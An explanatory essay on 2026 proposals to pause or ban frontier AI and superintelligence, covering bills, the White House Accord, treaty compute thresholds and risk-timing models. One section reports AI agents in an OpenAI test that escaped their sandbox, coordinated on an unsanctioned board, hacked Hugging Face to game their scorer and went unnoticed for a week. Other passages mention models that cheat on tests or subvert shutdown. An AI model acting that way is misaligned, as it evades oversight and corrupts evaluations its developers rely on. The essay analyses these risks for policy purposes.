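# Pausing or banning advanced AI: proposals, arms-control and pandemic precedents, enforcement, and the influence of protest

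## What is being proposed and how far it has got

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, legislators and a few heads of AI companies have proposed slowing, suspending or forbidding the development of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some proposals would add a few weeks to a company's schedule, while one American bill would allow prison sentences of up to twenty years. By December 2026 there were bills in Washington and London, a voluntary accord between President Donald Trump and six technology companies, and a British plan for an agreement among the G20 countries. None of the bills had become law, and the accord does not slow AI development.

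In this debate, *frontier AI* means the most capable current models and the work of building their successors. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though bills and draft treaties define it differently.

### Making a frontier model

A frontier model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that do nothing useful yet. Engineers spread them over many thousands of specialised chips and run a training algorithm on an enormous body of text, code and images. At each step of this first stage, called pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of the data, and the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The model then practises tasks such as programming, and the algorithm makes the approaches that scored well more likely.

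Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Their rule of thumb for pretraining is about six operations per parameter per fragment of data. A model with a trillion parameters and twenty trillion fragments therefore needs roughly 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This number matters to anyone designing a halt because large amounts of compute require many chips, which fill buildings and draw power, so inspectors can in principle count them. Better algorithms, which get the same performance out of less compute, are much harder to stop, partly because an employee who leaves a company can remember them.

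Until recently, people did nearly all of the work of developing AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models went in only four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. If models come to do the rest of the research too, the result is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI again. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) says this has started across the industry and has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. In November, ABC News reported that an outside group had found Anthropic developing its models twice as fast as the year before (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

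That is why the argument over whether to build such models is now largely about speed. If AI halves the time needed to produce the next model, evaluators have half as long to examine the current one. AI might speed up their work by as much, but it does not speed up the work of parliaments and regulators.

### From a working brake to a permanent ban

The mildest proposal would not require anyone to slow down yet. Its supporters want the means of slowing AI development to exist before anyone needs them. These include outside inspectors inside the companies, ways of counting chips, and a line between governments for reporting accidents. Amodei's proposal for "embedded evaluators" is one example. The evaluators would come from an independent organisation and have the same access as an ordinary employee. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Without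 them, nobody outside a company could tell whether it was keeping a promise to delay a model.

Pacing means holding development to a chosen rate without stopping it. In Amodei's version, companies keep training models but take adequate time to align them (make them reliably do what their developers intend) and add safeguards, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Amodei writes that "progress will still seem fast." The term doesn't specify a rate, so a two-week delay and a two-year delay would both count as pacing, and much of the disagreement over the idea is about how long the delay should be.

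A conditional pause lets developers continue until a stated event, such as a failed safety test, and then stops them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) informally promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Someone has to decide when such a condition is met, and in this case it is the company that would lose by stopping.

A fixed pause ends on a set date. This makes it the simplest halt to state, but the date doesn't depend on whether researchers have solved the problem. Other proposals would prohibit development until a condition is met, such as scientists agreeing that it is safe to proceed or a regulator being in place. If the condition is demanding enough, such a ban could last as long as a permanent one. The strictest proposals set no condition and would ban superintelligence permanently.

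### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. Thousands of people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. It had no legal force, and no leading laboratory paused.

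The same institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, which is also non-binding. The request had changed from a fixed pause to a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Signatories ranged from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI, to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

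A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, proposed the full text of an international agreement, which the statement had lacked. No government has signed the agreement, which would hold off superintelligence until people can develop it safely. The drafters acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and some opportunities for authoritarian rule would remain, but they think racing is worse.

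In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", a phrase Amodei adopted two months later. "Plan A", a proposal under the title AI 2040, also appeared that July. Neither the letter nor the proposal has legal force.

On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would forbid anyone to develop, deploy or operate superintelligence in the UK. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers from several parties wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. The campaign group ControlAI published the letter. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. Bills that start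 this way seldom pass without the government's help, and the government has said that this one is not the right approach. The bill is not law, and its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principle, was due on 13 November.

The American counterpart, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, goes further. Sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, it would ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and the sponsors' summary includes no condition for lifting the ban. Work on "advanced AI" short of superintelligence would pause until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as subverting a shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence that had been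 built. Companies that broke the rules would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to twenty years in prison, which the sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawful work on nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. Congress has not passed it, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it if that doesn't change before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

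Amodei's first essay, published the same month, proposed a three-step plan. First, each company takes in embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support for this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, the democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify one. Anthropic committed to the first step, but the other two also depend on other companies and governments.

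Washington instead produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the six companies signed on 29 September. The name is misleading because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records. The Accord therefore concerns frontier AI in general and is unrelated to the ban that Sobel and Sanders want. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Amodei, and Musk, who had also signed the 2023 pause letter, for xAI.

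The text is short. Its starting point, in the passages that appear in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Companies that train and deploy frontier models should then set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
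- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

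None of the four layers limits speed, even though the meeting followed calls from technology executives to slow down. A company could honour all four and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Amodei later wrote that the Accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. That seems generous, because an auditor who assesses whether controls work may visit once a year, and nothing in the third layer calls for giving auditors the access an employee has.

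Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The law would set a minimum, and states could mostly go further. Amodei heads a company, Anthropic, and his outline has no legal force. Anthropic has taken some steps itself, including delaying its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

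On the same day, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on one principle, that humans always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The lawmakers who wrote in September had asked Burnham to use that presidency to pursue an international agreement against superintelligence, but the compact as announced contains no ban. So far it is a British policy aim, and no other government has signed up to it.

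The newest proposal is from Microsoft, which is outside the Accord. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait*, dated December 2026, backs mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. In one heading, it also promises legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, but in the summary it asks only for a "conversation" about whether to put them off-limits.

### Who disagrees with whom

Prohibitionists, who include Sanders, Casar, Sobel, ControlAI and MIRI, think that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that approaching one more slowly does not reduce the danger. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares this to driving in thick fog somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 km/h to 50 helps little: "You need to stop the car!" After the second essay offered a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve the next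 ones, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50.

Advocates of pacing answer that the danger can be reduced. Amodei writes that careful training, better tools for looking inside models and a willingness to hold a model back can make the risks "very small". He calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" because it would forgo great benefits and might let authoritarian states develop the technology first. Much of this argument depends on the first claim. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it, and finds even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate". Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gives the doubters some support.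 According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. This is a reason to distrust confident promises, but it does not settle whether a year or two of extra work would be enough.

For those who put competition with China first, the main objection to slowing down is that AI will bring economic and military power, and a country that slows on its own hands that power to a rival that may not slow. The Trump administration is closest to this view. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Trump has vowed not to "stifle" the technology and that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The same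 White House has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Others share the worry about China, including Amodei, who wants to keep restricting exports to China while talking to Beijing about safety. But he also argues that the United States has other means of slowing China down, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees with him on this point.

A last group doubts that the debate should be about the speed of development. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because businesses, hospitals and courts adopt new tools slowly however good the tools become. They want governments to build resilience, meaning defences that still hold when somebody misuses a model or a model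 fails. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands because, they argue, such policies concentrate power and make society more fragile. A prohibitionist would reply that resilience depends on society surviving its first serious accident and learning from it, which might not be possible with superintelligence.

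## Would stopping make advanced AI safer?

Anyone who wants a temporary halt to frontier AI on safety grounds has to accept three premises:

1. If development continues at its present speed, there is a substantial chance of catastrophe.
2. People can learn how to make AI safer while its capabilities stand still.
3. The risk that a halt removes outweighs the benefits that the world forgoes by waiting.

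A permanent ban could work even if researchers never learned anything more about safety, because nobody would build dangerous models, but the world would never get the benefits of advanced AI.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

The best-documented evidence from 2026 is an accident at OpenAI. In July the company tested how well several of its models could hack, running them as agents, which work through long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated the hack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had never sanctioned, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents used the board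 and 700 of them joined the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). By then the agents could already produce the test answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents to it until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and mentions "pacing capabilities when needed" as part of the response.

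Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small. OpenAI was also running the agents with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and had given them very large budgets for tasks that may have been impossible. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often AI misbehaves in ordinary use, but much better evidence that capable agents can take up a goal no person gave them, recruit one another to it and hide what they are doing, while a leading company fails to notice for a week. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, though Amodei describes the similar cases elsewhere as less severe. He fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm with the same inclinations and more ability could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked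 computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei sees unreleased models, but this is a judgement, and he gives no calculation for it.

Estimates of the chance of something far worse differ enormously. The economist Li Gan compares several in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses 75% in a worked example in which every company goes at full speed. The example covers the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Samotsvety Forecasting put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100. In surveys of AI researchers, the medians are 5 to 10%. These figures cover different events over different periods, and nobody can have a track record in forecasting something that has never happened. But the first premise doesn't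 depend on the high estimates, because even a 5% chance of permanently losing control would be far more than regulators tolerate from any other industry.

### What anyone would do with the time

Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because there was no good way to use the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or cheating, so slowing down to study how to align them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, so researchers can observe the misbehavior and test remedies. Amodei now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

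I think most of this is right about alignment research, but the same essay also suggests using the time for public deliberation over how society should use AI, which parliaments could have started in 2023. Also, if stronger models always make better subjects for safety research, it will always seem too early to stop.

The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown of a year or two would be far too short. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown", because the field is not close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping with the research. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. By comparison, Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model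 to improve the next ones. The group estimates from its modelling that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

The disagreement is about how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which Gan points out nobody has measured. In his scenario, which takes its main numbers from the AI Futures Project, safety research has to cut the danger from the final model by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings, to keep it under roughly 5% a month. If the laboratory uses all its chips for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is at least 17 months. If research is half as productive, it takes almost three years. A 5% monthly risk is still high, and cutting it another hundredfold would add about a year and a half at the faster rate or three years at the slower one. Amodei's "year or two" therefore assumes productive research and a fairly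 tolerant standard, while Lifland's "many years" follows if the research is less productive or the standard is stricter.

### When waiting lowers the total risk

A pause can also make things worse, which is easier to see by separating two kinds of danger. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) traces this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

Step risk arises each time a developer trains a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. State risk builds up for as long as a model of a given ability is in use, since each month gives it another chance to act against its developers' intentions. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which by itself adds state risk and does not reduce step risk, so delay helps only if people use the time to learn or prepare.

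Suppose that moving to the next model carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, that staying with the current one carries a 0.1% risk each month, and that each month of safety research removes 3% of the remaining risk from the move. This example leaves out everything that happens after the move.

- If the developer goes ahead today, the risk is 10%.
- If it pauses for a year first, the step risk falls to 10% × 0.97¹², or 6.9%. Waiting adds about 1.2%, and the total is about 8%.
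- If the current model is already dangerous, at 1% a month, the same pause adds about 11% and the total rises to 17.5%.

In the first month, research lowers step risk by 0.3 percentage points, so waiting reduces total risk only if the current model's monthly risk is below that. If the research achieves nothing, any pause raises total risk. The example also assumes that the current model stays in use. A halt that stopped new training and also withdrew dangerous models would reduce state risk too, but it would be much harder on users.

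Gan gives the general rule. The *hazard* is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the monthly hazards gives a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The value of a short pause, per month, is then

value = m × A − w

where m is the share of later hazard that a month's research removes, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of standing still with the current model. At the start of Gan's 18-month scenario this comes to 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, so a month's wait removes roughly a twelfth of the danger ahead. After month 15.9 the value is negative. By then the model in use is dangerous, and there is little hazard left for new knowledge to reduce.

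In Gan's model, the timing of a pause matters, and a panicked stop at the last moment could be worse than no stop at all. The model's numbers are not evidence that pausing works, because Gan chose the value of m so that a one-year pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, which was the AI Futures Project's guess about a regime of strict outside risk assessment.

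### Bostrom's case against a long wait

Even if a pause lowers the risk, people will die during it while waiting for medicine that superintelligence might provide. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom asks how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence to become safer.

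The simplest version assumes that people have 40 years left on average, that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and that failure would kill everyone at once. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the risk of failure. This holds for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would drop to 33%.

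Bostrom then lets the risk fall with time. Let p₀ be the risk at launch today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a success (1/1,400). The delay that maximises expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Roughly, waiting pays for as long as a year of safety work saves more lives in expectation than a year of ordinary mortality takes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays, among others:

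| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longest when the initial risk is high and safety progress is slow but real. Faster progress makes a long wait unnecessary, while very slow progress usually makes it pointless. Some of the results are sensitive to small changes in assumptions. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best delay is zero. If people discount future years of life by 3% annually, it becomes 29 years, but if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it returns to zero.

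In a later version of the model, safety research speeds up once the finished system exists, because researchers can then test it directly. The best plan is then often to move quickly until the technology is available and pause for months or a few years before full deployment. But Gan finds that, in his scenario, an early pause is best unless research becomes more productive as models improve and old knowledge also loses its value. If productivity triples and half the early knowledge loses its value, the best moment for a one-year pause moves from the start to the ninth month.

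The basic model also overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes that 1 in 40 people, or 2.5%, die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. With an initial risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, using 0.8% lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

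Most critics object to the ethics instead. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that the calculation leaves out future generations and ignores what living people want. Few would accept a serious risk of everyone dying by 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent before anyone takes such a gamble. The model also treats a 20% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of one person in five, although only the first could end humanity. One critic, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality.

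Bostrom replies there that he does not hold this view all things considered, and that it is worth working out what one part of a complicated ethics implies. He also doubts that voters and governments give much weight to people in the distant future. That is a fair defence of writing the paper, but not of using it to set policy, and Bostrom says explicitly that it does not support any particular policy by itself. In earlier work, he found that even very long delays can be right if future generations count and the delay lowers the risk of extinction.

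### How a halt could backfire

Halts have side effects, and the one that technical people raise most often is overhang. Chipmakers may go on making chips during a halt, and researchers may go on finding better algorithms. When the halt ends, developers can use all the accumulated chips and algorithms, and capabilities jump. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory's compute quadruples in a year, which doubles the speed of its research when it resumes.

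The usual reply is that a pause should also limit how fast development resumes. After a year's pause, Gan's laboratory could follow its old schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In this model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed. It falls to 15% with a one-year pause that moves research compute to safety and then resumes at the old pace, and to 20% with a similar pause that starts six weeks later and resumes with the full share of research compute. Overhang therefore reduces the value of a pause in the model but doesn't eliminate it. It is a bigger problem for a long ban that covers only large training runs. Bostrom warns that such a ban might last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, when nobody could govern them.

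A halt could also pass power to less careful developers. Work might continue in secret or move to less cooperative states, and an exemption for national security would push it into the military, where there is less outside oversight. This is a strong objection to a halt that binds only conscientious developers, and it is most often raised about China catching up. Supporters of a halt answer that the risk is a reason to seek an agreement covering every serious developer. Even under such an agreement, rivals would have to worry about cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), also by Gan, models how growing compute shortens the time a rival would need to catch up during a pause.

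Covering everyone, though, requires enforcement, and Bostrom fears that a strong control apparatus would push the world in a totalitarian direction. The seriousness of this risk depends on what inspectors have to monitor. As long as frontier training needs buildings full of specialised chips, inspectors can watch a modest number of sites and leave private citizens alone. But as hardware and algorithms improve, people will be able to build dangerous AI on smaller and smaller machines, so a permanent ban would need more intrusive inspection every decade. A halt of a few years would mostly avoid this problem, provided that it ends, but Bostrom thinks even a brief moratorium could become permanent.

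Companies might also waste a pause, filling in forms while neglecting the research that matters. In Gan's model, a pause during which all the chips serve customers produces safety knowledge at half the usual rate, whereas moving the idle research chips to safety work more than doubles the rate. A rule could require companies to move the chips, but inspectors would then have to tell safety research from capability research. The model also leaves out safety work that makes AI more capable.

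Kapoor and Narayanan, now writing with Rishi Bommasani, still expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on people and organisations than on capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they call AI transformative and take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They urge institutional reform as well as resilience. If they are right, a delay will help little unless institutions use it to adapt, and they can begin much of that work without a delay. If AI can go from automating research to escaping control within 18 months, as in the AI Futures Project's example, few institutions will adapt in time unless somebody slows AI development.

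The policy writer Anton Leicht objects to a pause after which development resumes in a worse position. His objection is a useful test for any proposal because the harms can add up. A pause could leave more chips idle, shrink the lead of careful developers, and convince a public that has seen no catastrophe that the warnings were false. Bostrom similarly argues that stopping too early could leave people unwilling to stop again when it would do more good. Lifland's plan at least covers the possibility that talks with China fail, in which case development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Developers would then have whatever researchers had learned during the pause, but China would have used the same months to catch up.

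## Deciding what exactly is forbidden

Whether a halt lasts one year or forty, developers need to know whether work is legal before they start it. Current proposals restrict the compute used to train a model, what the finished model can do, certain kinds of research, or the use of AI to carry out that research. The more detailed drafts combine several of these restrictions.

### Limits on training compute

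The most detailed numbers are in MIRI's draft treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It sorts new training runs by size:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must first show its code and data to an international technical body. Inspectors from the United States and China then have to approve the run in writing at the site, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
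- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

The draft treaty lets people keep using existing models but caps the compute for training them further at 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many were free to download, so a treaty could not remove them from circulation.

A limit on chips backs up the limits on training. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (the Nvidia chip used as the unit of measurement) would have to keep it at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, they reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but need two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴. A small company could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold unnoticed but would find it hard to train a forbidden model.

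Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore propose limits on training compute, which a developer can calculate in advance. The US and China could each veto changes to these thresholds, although the head of the technical body could make an urgent change that lasts 30 days.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, with regulation starting at 10²¹ FLOP and a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban. By the time of this draft, two years later, algorithms had improved, so the same limit was more permissive.

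Thresholds in actual law are higher and less restrictive. The European Union's is 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force, used 10²⁶, according to GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. Both were written to impose extra duties, such as reporting, on developers who cross the threshold, while letting them continue. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that compute should be used only in this way, as a filter to select models for closer examination. Setting a filter too low makes some companies fill in unnecessary forms, but setting a ban too low stops harmless work, and setting it too high may permit the model it was meant to prevent.

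A compute limit also has to specify which operations count. A developer can have a large model write the training data for a small one, and the small model looks legal if only its own training counts. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* propose tracing a model's output back through every computation that could have changed it. That closes the loophole but makes the bookkeeping much more complicated.

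The compute a model uses when it answers questions is a bigger gap. Many current models give better answers when they work longer on a question, which adds nothing to their training total. Training compute is also a less reliable guide to ability than it was. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because the company focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, replies that letting a model think long enough to be dangerous may need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. This may hold for a while, but Barnett also notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

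### A fixed limit after two years

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, makes a good test case because its developer published the necessary figures. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token (fragment of data), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the training compute was

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or a little over three times MIRI's limit. To stay legal, DeepSeek would have had to stop after about 4.5 trillion tokens.

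Suppose the limit had taken effect at that moment and algorithms had kept improving. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would have matched DeepSeek-V3 after 13 months, and after two years it would have achieved what took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. This does not make the model nine times as capable. The threefold figure measures the fall in compute needed for a fixed ability, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates from the rise in ability at a fixed amount of compute.

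Other estimates are higher. Amodei guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* records, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much larger number by following the cheapest model to reach each level of ability. The effect on a 10²⁴ limit is as follows:

| Progress per year | What a legal run is worth after two years, in FLOP at the start | Limit needed after two years to hold ability constant | Time until that limit falls to 10²² FLOP |
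|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 4× | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²² | 3.3 years |
| 60× | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 years |

The last column matters most for enforcement, because 16 unmonitored H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in a week. The 60× estimate is shaky, since it depends partly on subjective weights, and it comes from an institute that wants governments to restrict AI research. But even at 3×, a ban that lasts decades fails unless the limit keeps falling or algorithms stop improving.

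Arms-control treaties have used numerical limits before. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Unlike a cap on kilotons, though, a fixed cap on FLOP would become less strict over time, because the same amount of computation can train a more capable model each year.

A cap might hold up better than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it estimates between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between parameters and data. Developers limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would benefit less from discoveries like these. They would also struggle to make them, since Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that some of the best improvements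 took a lot of compute to develop and test. But this evidence comes from years when compute was growing about fourfold annually, and a cap would give researchers a strong reason to look for improvements that work at small scale.

How quickly officials can lower a threshold therefore matters nearly as much as where they first set it. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution. If that took a year, the old threshold would become three times as lenient in the meantime, by the lowest of these estimates.

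### Definitions of superintelligence

A limit based on what a model can do doesn't go out of date in this way, and it covers a dangerous model however little compute went into it. But it is hard to write a definition that a court can apply.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has two definitions of superintelligence, and an AI need only meet one to count. The first definition in Sanders and Casar covers AI that can "match or exceed" people's mental abilities in "a broad range" of areas, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government. This wording comes from the sponsors' summary; Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that they announced the bill before releasing its full text.

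Read literally, the first definition probably covers models already on sale in late 2026. It does not specify which humans to compare them with, or how many domains make a broad range. Models on the market outperform human virologists at solving problems with laboratory protocols, according to an August 2026 report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The report also describes an open AI safety problem on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a similar amount of time. In September, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a record score in mathematics, with Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in programming. These models easily meet the definition if they are compared with an average adult, though they might not if they had to match the best specialist in every field, which the definition does not require.

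A judge might read "superintelligence" more narrowly, because the sponsors can hardly intend destruction orders and prison terms for products that millions of people use. The bill's temporary pause on "advanced AI" would also have little left to apply to if the permanent ban covered today's leading models. Sanders's office also reads the term more narrowly. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement in which the office described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence", so matching humans would not be enough. But the statement also includes systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" in the ban, whereas under the summary, the agency would supervise the removal of such abilities.

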